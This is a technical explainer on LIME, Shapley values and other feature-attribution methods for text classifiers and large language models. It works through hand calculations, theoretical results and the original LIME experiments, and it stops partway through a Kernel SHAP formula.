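# LIME and other feature-attribution methods applied to large language models: what the scores show and what they do not

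## What a feature attribution is

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input, such as each word of a text, a score for how much it contributed to that output. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They designed it for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. Researchers now apply LIME and similar methods to large language models, which write their answers word by word, and much of the difficulty in interpreting the scores comes from this difference.

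### Classifiers and language models

A text classifier takes a document, such as a film review, and a fixed set of classes, such as positive, negative and neutral (Tsvetkov, 2022). Most classifiers return a probability for each class. A review might get 0.90 for positive, 0.07 for negative and 0.03 for neutral. These probabilities are the whole output, so it is easy to choose which number to explain. Ribeiro and colleagues write the classifier as a function f, let f(x) be the probability that the input x belongs to one particular class, and explain each class separately. The number that an attribution explains is called the target score.

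A large language model (LLM) has no such short list. It is a neural network, made of many connected computing units whose numerical settings come from training. It takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the software picks one of these words, adds it to the input and runs the model again, repeating this many times for a long answer. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77 and that of "your" to 0.17.

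Strictly, the steps apply to tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes and generates. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words. Words in other languages are split into more tokens. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers. A method that scores tokens may therefore give three scores to one German noun, and someone has to decide how to combine them.

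The important difference for attribution is the number of outputs. A classifier returns one small set of probabilities per document. An LLM that writes a 200-token answer produces 200 sets, each covering its entire vocabulary and depending on both the user's question and what the model has already written. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model may give a high probability to "Charles" and then, with "Charles" added to the text, a high probability to "Darwin". The probability of "Darwin" therefore depends partly on the question and partly on "Charles". No single number is the obvious one to explain, so anyone who wants an attribution has to choose one.

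An LLM can also classify text. Jurafsky and Martin describe a prompt that has the model complete a statement about the sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan". The user then compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The target score is as clear as it is for any classifier, so attribution methods from 2016 apply with little change.

BERT and its smaller descendant DistilBERT are language models in the sense that they learned by predicting missing words, but they do not write text. Engineers usually train them further as classifiers. Many papers with "language models" in the title report experiments on such classifiers, and their results may not hold for a model that generates an answer.

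### Post-hoc, local and model-agnostic

Some models need no separate explanation. In a small decision tree every branching point is a rule that a person can read. Neural networks offer nothing of the kind, so researchers explain them post hoc: they take a finished model as it is and apply an outside method to its predictions. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, contrast this with built-in explanations, which a model produces together with its prediction. (NLP is natural language processing, the field that builds software for human language.)

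A local explanation covers one prediction, or the model's behaviour on inputs very close to one input, while a global explanation describes the model as a whole. Global explanations would be more useful, but deep networks are so complicated that much recent research has settled for local ones, as MIT CSAIL's *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want* notes. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter a great deal across a dataset and hardly at all in a single prediction, or the reverse, so a high score for "wonderful" in one review is no evidence of its importance in the next.

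Model-agnostic methods work on any model because they treat it as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. This is useful when a company offers access to its model only through a website or programming interface. LIME is post-hoc, local and model-agnostic. The other attribution methods discussed below are also post-hoc and local, but several need access to the model's internals.

### Scores for the words of a review

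Take an invented four-word film review, "Wonderful acting, dull plot", and a classifier that gives it a probability of 0.70 of being positive. Suppose that the same classifier gives an empty review 0.50. An attribution might look like this:

| Word | Score |
|---|---|
| Wonderful | +0.40 |
| acting | +0.05 |
| dull | −0.25 |
| plot | 0.00 |

A positive score means the word pushed the prediction towards "positive", and a negative score means it pushed the other way. Software often shows the scores as coloured highlighting, with green for one direction and red for the other. Ribeiro and colleagues give a medical example in which a model predicts flu, the patient's sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

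In the notation of Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, an attribution for a model f and an input x with d parts is a list of d numbers, φ(f, x) = (φ₁, …, φ_d). The scores in the table add up to 0.20, which is exactly the difference between 0.70 for the review and 0.50 for the empty text. Researchers call this property completeness:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

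Here x′ is the reference input, which the method compares with x. Only some attribution methods guarantee completeness, so scores cannot always be read as shares of a total.

The reference is easy to overlook, but changing it can change the scores. The +0.40 contribution of "wonderful" could be measured against an empty space, a neutral word such as "ordinary", or an average over many other reviews, and these comparisons need not give the same number. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions, and that a study should report its assumptions along with its scores. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction (1 would mean that two methods put the features in the same order). This disagreement does not show that any method is wrong,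 since each may be correctly computing a different quantity, but it does mean that a word's importance has no fixed value until someone specifies how to measure it.

The parts can be words, tokens, sentences or whole documents in a prompt. For images, they are usually patches of similar pixels. The choice of parts matters more as inputs grow. Ribeiro and colleagues observed that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, nobody can be expected to understand it, even if they can see every weight. Four scores for a four-word review are easy to take in, but scoring every token in an LLM prompt can produce tens of thousands.

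### Three families of methods

Attribution methods obtain their scores in three main ways.

Perturbation methods change the input, usually by removing or replacing some of its words, and measure how the output changes. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) classifies LIME as a perturbation method, while *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) classifies it as a surrogate method, meaning one that fits a simple model to imitate the complicated one. Both labels are accurate, because LIME perturbs the text to collect data and then fits a simple model to those data.

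Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to very small changes in the input. A gradient is a slope, the rate at which one number changes as another changes slightly. A word such as "dull" cannot be changed slightly, so these methods use the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the network uses to represent the token's meaning and that can change by any amount. The gradient contains one slope for each number in the list, and the method combines the slopes into a single score for the token. The calculation runs backwards through the network from output to input, so it requires access to the model's internals.

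Attention methods use numbers that the model computes anyway. LLMs and BERT-type classifiers are transformers, a kind of network that repeatedly updates its representation of each token by mixing in information from other tokens. The attention weights are the proportions of the mixture. If the weight from "plot" to "dull" is high, a large share of the new representation of "plot" comes from "dull". A transformer has many layers, each with several sets of weights, and individual sets can specialize in one kind of relation, so a high weight does not necessarily mean that a token is important to the output. Jurafsky and Martin show one set that links direct objects to their verbs, and another that links a pronoun to an earlier mention of the same person. To get one score per token, an attention method has to merge the weights from all of these sets in some way.

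In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) ran a method from each family on the same model, a DistilBERT classifier trained on short sentences from film reviews. The gradient method, integrated gradients, gave high scores to words like "wonderful" and "engaging". The attention method, which combines weights across layers, often gave high scores to punctuation, function words and a special marker that the model's software adds to the text. The perturbation method was a version of SHAP, a relative of LIME that uses game theory. It identified words that bear on sentiment, but its scores were noisy and varied from run to run.

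Kancharla concludes that integrated gradients was the most reliable of the three methods, but the study is small and rests on one person's inspection of the output. A more basic problem is that Kancharla judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words plausibly influence the prediction, when faithfulness should concern how accurately an explanation represents what the model did. A method that highlights the words a human reader would choose does well on that test whether or not the classifier used them. Lyu and colleagues give the example of an explanation of a sentiment classifier that highlights "the" and "a" instead of "awesome". The explanation may be wrong, or the classifier may really be relying on "the" and "a", and a reader cannot tell which from the highlighting alone.

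### Three questions about one highlighted text

A text with "wonderful" highlighted in green can seem to answer three questions at once: which words the output depended on, how the model computed the output from those words, and whether its reasons were good. Each question requires different evidence, and the sections below examine how far attributions can answer each one.

Dependence concerns inputs and outputs only. If the classifier's verdict depended on "wonderful", changing only that word should change the probability, which anyone with access to the classifier can test. Attribution methods were built for questions of this type and are most likely to succeed on them. But the effect of one word can depend on which others are present, and a single score per word can't show this, so deleting "wonderful" would not necessarily lower the probability by exactly the 0.40 in the table above.

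Computation is a harder matter, because very different processes can produce identical results. Lyu and colleagues give the example of two sorting algorithms that put every possible list in the same order through entirely different steps. Two classifiers could likewise return the same probabilities for every possible text. A model-agnostic method uses only those probabilities, so if it uses the same perturbed texts for both classifiers, it must give them the same scores, however much their internal workings differ.

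Researchers disagree about whether it is a defect for a method to give the same scores to two models that behave identically. Some treat this as a requirement, called implementation invariance, and Sarpong and Commey include it among the standard axioms for attribution methods. Lyu and colleagues reject it as a condition of faithfulness because it forces one explanation onto models that may reason differently. Much of the disagreement goes away when we distinguish how a model's output depends on its input from how the model computes that output. Two classifiers with identical behaviour depend on their input words in the same way, so identical scores are correct about dependence, but they cannot show which internal process each classifier used.

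Mechanistic interpretability is a line of research separate from feature attribution. According to Atakishiyev and colleagues, it looks for the parts of a network that carry out particular functions and for the connections between them. Attention weights also come from inside the model, but they can mislead users about what the model relies on. Lyu and colleagues report an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to pay minimal attention to "he" and "she" while it continued to rely on gender in its predictions, so a user who trusted the attention weights would have thought the model unbiased.

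Attribution scores do not show whether the model's reasons were good. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a coincidental pattern in the dataset that would be useless on text from anywhere else.

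This is a success for LIME, since the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem. The scores only identified the words, and a person who knew something about religion and email headers had to recognize that they were bad reasons. That kind of check works best when the words look wrong. A crude film classifier that only counted pleasant adjectives would also highlight "wonderful", which would look sensible. A reader would notice the flaw only when the classifier highlighted the same word as positive in a review that begins "Hardly a wonderful film".

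## How LIME explains one prediction of a text classifier

To explain a prediction, LIME makes thousands of copies of the text, each with some words deleted, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a simple formula to the resulting probabilities. Each word in the formula adds or subtracts a fixed amount, which LIME shows the user as that word's score.

### From a text to a list of scores

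The developers' blog post *LIME* (2016) uses the example sentence "I hate this movie". The software lists the distinct words and marks each one as present (1) or absent (0), so the full sentence becomes (1, 1, 1, 1) and "I hate movie" becomes (1, 1, 0, 1). LIME turns each list back into ordinary text before running the classifier, so the scores always belong to words, even if the classifier is a neural network that works with embeddings.

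The list has one entry for each distinct word, however often the word occurs. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe a document that contains "good" ten times. When the software deletes "good", it removes all ten occurrences. If a review uses "not" once about the acting and once about the ending, LIME therefore gives both uses a single score.

Four words allow only 16 combinations, counting the full sentence and the empty one. A review with 100 distinct words allows about 10³⁰, so LIME uses a random sample, by default 5,000 copies. For each copy, it picks a number from 1 to the number of distinct words, with every value equally likely, and deletes that many distinct words at random. On average, a copy loses about half of its distinct words. For this review, only about 50 of the 5,000 copies will lack exactly one distinct word.

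The classifier returns a probability for each copy. LIME then fits a linear regression to these probabilities, giving more weight to errors on copies that are closer to the original. The regression finds a starting value and one number per word, so that adding the starting value to the numbers for the words present in each copy gives totals as close as possible to the classifier's probabilities.

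The last step limits the explanation to at most K words. Ribeiro and colleagues select these words with Lasso, a kind of regression that sets most of its coefficients to exactly zero, and then repeat the fit with only those words. According to its documentation, the current LIME package instead adds words to the regression one at a time by default if K is six or less. For larger K, it fits all the words together and keeps those with the largest weights. A word missing from the list may still have affected the prediction but ranked just below the cut-off.

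### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimization problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

For text, they measure the error L and the proximity πₓ as follows:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², summed over all copies in the sample Z

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | the text whose prediction the user wants to explain |
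| x′ | the same text as a list of ones, one for each distinct word (in the previous section x′ stood for a reference input) |
| z and z′ | one perturbed copy, as text and as a list of ones and zeros |
| Z | the sample of perturbed copies |
| f | the classifier, with f(z) its probability for the class in question |
| G | the family of simple models to choose from, here linear models |
| g | one model from G, with g(z′) = w_g · z′, the sum of the weights of the words present |
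| w_g | the weights of g, which become the scores |
| D | a distance between two texts, here the cosine distance |
| σ | the bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance |
| πₓ(z) | the proximity weight of the copy z |
| L | the weighted sum of squared differences between the classifier and the simple model |
| Ω(g) | a penalty for complexity: zero if g uses at most K words, infinite if it uses more |
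| ξ(x) | the explanation, meaning the g with the smallest total |

"Argmin" means the g that makes the expression in brackets as small as possible. The function exp(−u) equals 1 when u is 0 and falls towards 0 as u grows, so a copy identical to the original has a weight of 1. The published formula for g has no constant term, but the software adds one, called the intercept.

Using more words lowers one term in the bracket, the error, but raises the other, because the explanation becomes longer and less readable. Finding the best set of K words would take too much computation, so Ribeiro and colleagues use Lasso as a shortcut.

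The objective rewards only close imitation of the classifier on the sampled copies. It does not require completeness, as defined in the previous section, or an exact match between g and the classifier on the original text.

### A calculation by hand: "not good"

With two words there are only four possible texts, so the regression can be done by hand. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the probabilities of "positive" shown in the third column below, and all four texts have equal weight.

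| Text | Words present (not, good) | Classifier | Linear fit | Classifier minus fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not good | (1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.275 | −0.175 |
| good | (0, 1) | 0.90 | 0.725 | +0.175 |
| not | (1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.225 | +0.175 |
| (empty) | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.675 | −0.175 |

When every combination occurs once with the same weight, the score of a word is the average probability with the word minus the average probability without it:

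- "not": (0.10 + 0.40)/2 − (0.90 + 0.50)/2 = 0.25 − 0.70 = −0.45
- "good": (0.10 + 0.90)/2 − (0.40 + 0.50)/2 = 0.50 − 0.45 = +0.05

The intercept is 0.675. For "not good", the fitted model therefore predicts 0.675 − 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.275, when the classifier gave 0.10.

These weights minimize the total squared error, but the fit still misses all four points by 0.175 because the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" is present (an interaction). Without "not", adding "good" raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.90, an effect of +0.40. With "not", adding "good" lowers it from 0.40 to 0.10, an effect of −0.30. The score of +0.05 is the average of these two effects, so someone who saw only the scores would think that "good" hardly mattered to this classifier.

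The two effects differ by 0.70, and the linear fit spreads this difference evenly over the four texts, leaving an error of 0.175 on each. A formula with an extra term for the pair would fit all four exactly: 0.50, minus 0.10 if "not" is present, plus 0.40 if "good" is present, minus 0.70 if both are. The −0.70 comes from the two words together, so any method that reports one number per word has to divide it between them. The methods in the next section do this in different ways.

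LIME's scores can be checked by removing some words and comparing the classifier's new probability with the one the scores predict. The developers' *LIME* post does this for a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) trained on the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. The forest gave one newsgroup post a probability of 0.57 for atheism. The scores of "Host" and "NNTP", both from the email header, were 0.14 and 0.12. According to the developers, removing both words brought the probability close to the predicted 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31.

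The same check on "not good" gives a misleadingly good result. If we remove both words, the scores predict 0.10 + 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.50, which is exactly right. If we remove only "not", they predict 0.55, but the true value is 0.90. One correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that the effects add up, and testing this requires several deletions, including deletions of single words.

### Proximity weights and the bandwidth

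This example uses equal weights for simplicity. LIME itself weights each copy by its distance from the original, and Mardaoui and Garreau show that this distance has a simple form for text.

The software computes the cosine distance between two lists of ones and zeros, the list for the original and the list for the copy. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the original has d distinct words and the copy lacks s of them. The two lists share d − s ones, and their lengths are √d and √(d − s). The cosine is then (d − s) / (√d · √(d − s)), which simplifies to √(1 − s/d). Mardaoui and Garreau write the bandwidth as ν and the weight as

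exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²))

This expression does not depend on which words are missing. Deleting "not" from "I would not recommend this film" reverses its meaning, while deleting "this" barely changes it, but both copies get the same weight. "Local" in LIME's name therefore means that few words were deleted, even if the meaning changed.

At the default bandwidth of ν = 0.25, the weights are as follows:

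| Share of distinct words deleted | Weight |
|---|---|
| one quarter | 0.87 |
| one half | 0.50 |
| three quarters | 0.14 |
| all | 0.0003 |

A copy with half its words removed still gets half as much weight as the original. The default explanation therefore describes how the classifier behaves across a fairly wide range of texts with missing words, and only partly how it responds to small edits.

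A smaller bandwidth concentrates the weight on copies with few deletions, which can reverse the sign of a score. For example, suppose we reduce the weight of the empty text for "not good" to a quarter and leave the other three weights at 1. A real change of bandwidth would also lower the weights of the two one-word texts somewhat. The best fit now has an intercept of 0.90 and scores of −0.60 for "not" and −0.10 for "good". The score for "good" was slightly positive before, and the classifier has not changed. The fit is now less accurate on the empty text, with an error of 0.40, compared with 0.10 on each of the other three. The scores also no longer add up to −0.40, the difference between the full and the empty text.

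Mardaoui and Garreau found such a reversal with the actual software. In one of their documents, the word "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive score above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. A user who sees "came" highlighted as positive would have no reason to suspect that the colour depends on this setting, but can easily check by running LIME at several bandwidths and seeing which signs stay the same.

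### Where LIME provably finds the right words

A good way to test an explanation method is to apply it to a model so simple that the right explanation is obvious. If LIME failed on such a model, nobody should trust it on a neural network. Mardaoui and Garreau proved results about how LIME's default text implementation behaves on simple models, leaving out the step that selects K words.

A simple case is a model that returns 1 if a certain word is present and 0 otherwise. With enough copies of the text, each with words randomly removed, LIME gives that word a score of 1 and every other word 0.

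Suppose that a model returns 1 if all of p particular words are present and 0 otherwise. Under the paper's approximations for a wide bandwidth and a long text, each of these words scores about 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)) more than the irrelevant words, which score close to zero. This is 0.5 each for two required words and 0.3 each for three. LIME identifies the right words, but their scores are smaller than the effect of deleting them from the original text. With two required words, deleting either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, yet each scores only about 0.5, because many of the copies are already missing the other required word and the deletion makes no difference there.

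LIME's explanations are also linear in the model. If a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores, apart from sampling noise. The scores of a larger model can therefore be worked out from those of its parts. Mardaoui and Garreau consider a small decision tree for restaurant reviews that returns 1 if "food" is present, or if "about" and "everything" are both present. Under the same approximations, "food" gets about 0.7 and the other two words about 0.2 each. The two researchers ran LIME 100 times at its default settings on a review with 35 distinct words. The three words received high scores and the rest scored near zero, as the theory predicted.

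They also studied linear models that use TF-IDF, a standard way of turning a text into numbers. It gives a word a high value if the word is frequent in the document and rare in the collection. For these models, LIME's score for a word is approximately 1.36 times the product of the word's coefficient and its TF-IDF value. The constant is the same for every word, so LIME ranks the words correctly.

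These proofs hold when the number of copies is large. The number that guarantees stable scores grows with the ninth power of d and with a factor of e^(10/ν²), which is about 10⁶⁹ at the default bandwidth. This required number is an upper limit that comes from the method of proof, and the 100 runs on the restaurant review agreed well with the theory at only 5,000 copies. But the theorem offers no practical guarantee for long texts, so their stability has to be checked by experiment.

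Earlier work reached similar conclusions about LIME for tables of numbers, which divides each column into ranges and scores statements such as "the age of the house lies in this range". Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analysed a slightly simplified version on linear models. The scores were proportional to the model's slope for each feature, so features that the model ignored got zero. One model had ten features but computed only 10 times the first minus 10 times the second. LIME gave nonzero scores only to these two, about 11.4 and −4.1. The model depends equally strongly on both, so the difference in size comes from the method. When they changed the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53, the second feature's score dropped to zero. They advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients, and they also prove that the surrogate generally has some error even at the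 point it explains.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) extends the analysis to the default software and to nonlinear models. Features the model ignores still get a score of zero, and certain bandwidths can still reduce other scores to zero. Garreau and von Luxburg also found artefacts that could mislead users when the model divides its inputs into regions, as decision trees do. The text version of LIME does not divide features into ranges, so these artefacts may not occur there, but it is clearly still sensitive to bandwidth.

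Exact results about LIME exist only for models that a person could understand without it. No comparable theorem shows that LIME finds the right words for neural networks, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

### The original experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME with simulated users and real ones. They first tested whether LIME finds the words that a classifier uses. They trained two kinds of readable classifier, logistic regression and decision trees, on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, and limited each classifier to ten words per review. LIME also listed ten words, and on average it recovered more than 90% of the words that the classifier had used. A greedy method, which repeatedly removes the most influential word until the prediction changes, did much worse on the decision trees, because removing one word from a review often does not change a tree's prediction.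 LIME's result is strong, but the conditions were favourable because the classifiers used the presence of words, exactly as LIME does. Recall also does not test whether the scores have the right size or sign.

The second experiment tested whether a simulated user could tell which single predictions to trust. Ribeiro and colleagues labeled a random quarter of all words untrustworthy and counted a prediction as trustworthy if it stayed the same when those words were removed. The simulated user judged this from the explanation alone, by discounting the untrustworthy words in it. They scored the judgments by F1, which combines missed and mistaken acceptances into one figure with a maximum of 100. They report scores of 91.8 to 96.7 for LIME across four kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews, 81.7 to 94.3 for a gradient method based on a smooth approximation of the classifier, 45.0 to 58.1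 for the greedy method, and 14.2 to 14.8 for random lists of words.

The gap between LIME and the greedy and random methods comes partly from the rules of the test. Those two methods don't give words weights, so the simulated user rejected a prediction whenever the list contained any untrustworthy word. A random list of ten words avoids all untrustworthy words only about 6% of the time. The comparison with the gradient method is fairer, and LIME led that method by between about 2 points and more than 12.

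The experiments with people used the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re". Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on atheism and 819 on Christianity to measure how well this classifier would do on other text. They trained a second classifier on the newsgroup data after removing many of the words that would not generalize.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
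|---|---|---|
| Original data | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned data | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone choosing by the usual accuracy figure would pick the worse classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 100 people for each version of the experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants knew the basics of religion but were not machine-learning experts. They saw explanations of both classifiers' predictions for six posts, each listing six words, and most chose the better classifier. More participants chose correctly with LIME's explanations than with the greedy method's. Participants also did better when the six posts were chosen to cover many important words between them, a procedure called submodular pick. Even so, many participants chose correctly with the greedy explanations, so part of the benefit came from seeing any reasonable list of influential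 words.

In a further experiment, participants improved the worse classifier by marking words that it should not use. Ten people each saw ten explanations of ten words, and the researchers retrained a separate classifier without the words each person marked. Five new people then repeated this for each of the ten retrained classifiers, and five more for each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose over the rounds, although the participants never saw those pages. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average. With submodular pick, a chain of three participants removed about 200 words, and at least half of the users had selected 174 of them.

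The best-known LIME experiment used images. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
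| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large for such a small group. No comparison group looked at the same photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from having a second chance to think. Still, an image with everything except the snow greyed out is a strong hint, and a second look alone is unlikely to have raised the number from 12 to 25.

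In both the newsgroup and the husky experiments, the misleading features influenced the classifier individually, and a linear list of features shows that kind of influence most clearly. The experiments did not test whether users could discover a fault in how a classifier handles a combination of words, such as "not good".

### What LIME takes for granted

LIME's design relies on six assumptions. The classifiers of 2016 met several of them almost automatically. A random forest, for example, returns a single probability in a fraction of a second, and it's always the same for the same input. A later section examines whether these assumptions hold for a model that writes text.

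1. **The output is one number.** Two people who set out to explain the same prediction should arrive at the same function f and get the same value from it for any given text. If they could reasonably choose different functions, the scores depend on that choice, and we can test how much by computing them for both.

2. **The text consists of removable units that mean something to a reader.** LIME can describe only what depends on the presence or absence of these units. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro": no single patch of the image carries the sepia tone, so no list of patches can explain the prediction. For text, one test is to shuffle the words. All of them are still present, so LIME's formula must give the same value as before. If the classifier's probability changes a great deal, it depends on word order, which the formula leaves out.

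3. **Effects nearly add up.** The test is to make new copies that played no part in the fit and compare the classifier's probabilities with the formula's. The software also reports R², the share of the variation in the probabilities that the formula accounts for. In the equal-weight "not good" example it is 0.63, low enough to warn a user that something is missing. A high value is less conclusive, because a formula can fit most copies well and still be wrong about the deletion that the user cares about.

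4. **The classifier gives usable answers on mutilated text.** LIME learns from fragments such as "I movie", and its scores are only as meaningful as the classifier's probabilities for them. If the classifier has never encountered anything similar, it may be reacting to the strangeness of the fragment as well as to the missing word. We can replace words with plausible alternatives instead of deleting them and see whether the same words come out on top. A large change in the ranking would mean that the scores reflect the way of removing words as much as the words themselves.

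5. **Outputs are repeatable.** Running the classifier twice on one text should give the same probability. Even when it does, LIME's scores vary somewhat from run to run because the deletions are random. Repeating the whole procedure with different random deletions shows which scores are stable enough to report.

6. **Queries are cheap.** In 2016, 5,000 copies took under three seconds for a random forest of 1,000 trees on a laptop, while one explanation for the image network Inception took about ten minutes. At one second per query, 5,000 copies would take 83 minutes. It is tempting to use fewer: Interpreto, a software library for explaining language models, has a default of 100. For a text with 100 distinct words, though, the regression has to determine 101 numbers, including the intercept, and 100 copies are too few to do so without help from a penalty or a limit on the number of words.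 The practical test is to double the number of copies until the scores stop changing, and then to see whether the cost is still acceptable.

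## How Shapley values, gradients and single deletions differ from LIME

Most of LIME's 5,000 queries use copies of the text with many words removed. Deleting one word at a time from the full text takes fewer queries. Other methods average a word's effect over the orders in which words can be added, calculate gradients or use attention weights. On the two-word text "not good" from the previous section, these methods give different answers even on whether "good" raised or lowered the probability of "positive", because each computes a different quantity.

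### Deleting one word at a time

The leave-one-out score of a word is the target score for the full text minus the target score for the text without that word. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, write D for the set of all parts of the input and u(S) for the target score when only the parts in S are present. The score of part i is then

aᵢ = u(D) − u(D without i)

The classifier gave "not good" a probability of 0.10, "good" alone 0.90, "not" alone 0.40 and the empty text 0.50. The leave-one-out scores are 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80 for "not" and 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30 for "good". They add up to −1.10, but the full text's probability is only 0.40 lower than the empty text's, so leave-one-out scores are not complete.

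Single deletion needs only one query per word, plus one for the full text, and anyone can check its scores directly. Its main weakness is handling redundant words. Suppose a classifier gives "superb, wonderful film" a probability of 0.95, and either adjective alone is enough to produce that probability. Deleting either one changes nothing, so both score zero even though the prediction depends entirely on them.

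### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint profit among the players who produced it. Here the players are the words and the profit is the target score. We start with the empty text, add the words one by one, and record how much each word changes the probability. A word's Shapley value is the average of its changes over all possible orders of adding the words.

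For "not good" there are two orders:

| Order | Change when "not" arrives | Change when "good" arrives |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30 |
| "good" first | 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80 | 0.90 − 0.50 = +0.40 |
| Average | −0.45 | +0.05 |

The order decides only which words are already present when word i arrives, so the average can also run over sets of words. With d words in total and |S| words in the set S, the formula is

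φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ u(S with i) − u(S) ], summed over all sets S that do not contain i

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in S come before i. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! = 3 · 2 · 1.

The best argument for Shapley values is that they are the only scores with a certain combination of properties. Covert and colleagues list more than the proof needs, but four are enough:

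- Efficiency: the scores add up to u(D) − u(empty), which is completeness with the empty text as the reference.
- Symmetry: two words that make the same difference to every set of other words get the same score.
- Dummy: a word that never makes a difference scores zero.
- Additivity: if a target score is the sum of two others, each word's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

For "not good", these properties allow only one pair of scores. In the previous section, we wrote the classifier as 0.50, minus 0.10 if "not" is present, plus 0.40 if "good" is present, minus 0.70 if both are. By additivity, we can divide up each term separately. The −0.10 doesn't depend on "good", so by the dummy property and efficiency all of it goes to "not". Likewise, all of the +0.40 goes to "good". The −0.70 depends on both words in the same way, so by symmetry each gets −0.35. The totals are −0.10 − 0.35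 = −0.45 for "not" and 0.40 − 0.35 = +0.05 for "good".

Splitting the interaction in half is a reasonable convention when nothing distinguishes the two words, but the classifier contains no such split. Its output falls by 0.70 because the words occur together. Another rule could assign the whole drop to "not", since English speakers think of it as the word that reverses the meaning.

### Shapley values as a linear fit

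The Shapley values for "not good" are the same as the scores from the equal-weight linear fit in the previous section. This is true of any two-word text, but not of longer texts.

The fit's score for a word amounts to taking the change the word makes to each set of other words and averaging these changes with equal weight:

βᵢ = (1 / 2^(d−1)) · Σ [ u(S with i) − u(S) ], summed over the same sets S

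Game theorists call this the Banzhaf value and first used it to measure voting power. The Shapley value gives equal weight to each possible number of words already present, then divides that weight equally among the sets of that size. In a three-word text, the other two words form one empty set, two one-word sets and one pair. The Banzhaf value gives each of these four sets a weight of 1/4, while the Shapley value gives 1/3 to the empty set, 1/6 to each one-word set and 1/3 to the pair. In a two-word text, there is one set of each size, so both methods give each set a weight of 1/2.

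Consider again a model that returns 1 if all of p particular words are present and 0 otherwise. For each required word, the methods give these scores:

| Required words | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf (equal-weight fit) | LIME (long text, wide bandwidth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.20 |

The last column uses Mardaoui and Garreau's approximation. All four methods pick out the right words, but only the Shapley values add up to the whole effect, which is 1. The three Banzhaf values are 0.25 each, so they add up to 0.75.

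A different set of weights makes the linear fit return Shapley values for texts of any length. This is the idea behind Kernel SHAP, the model-agnostic version of SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They describe it as linear LIME plus Shapley values, and prove which proximity weights, error measure and penalty are needed. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) gives the weight of a copy with k of its d words present as proportional to

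(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

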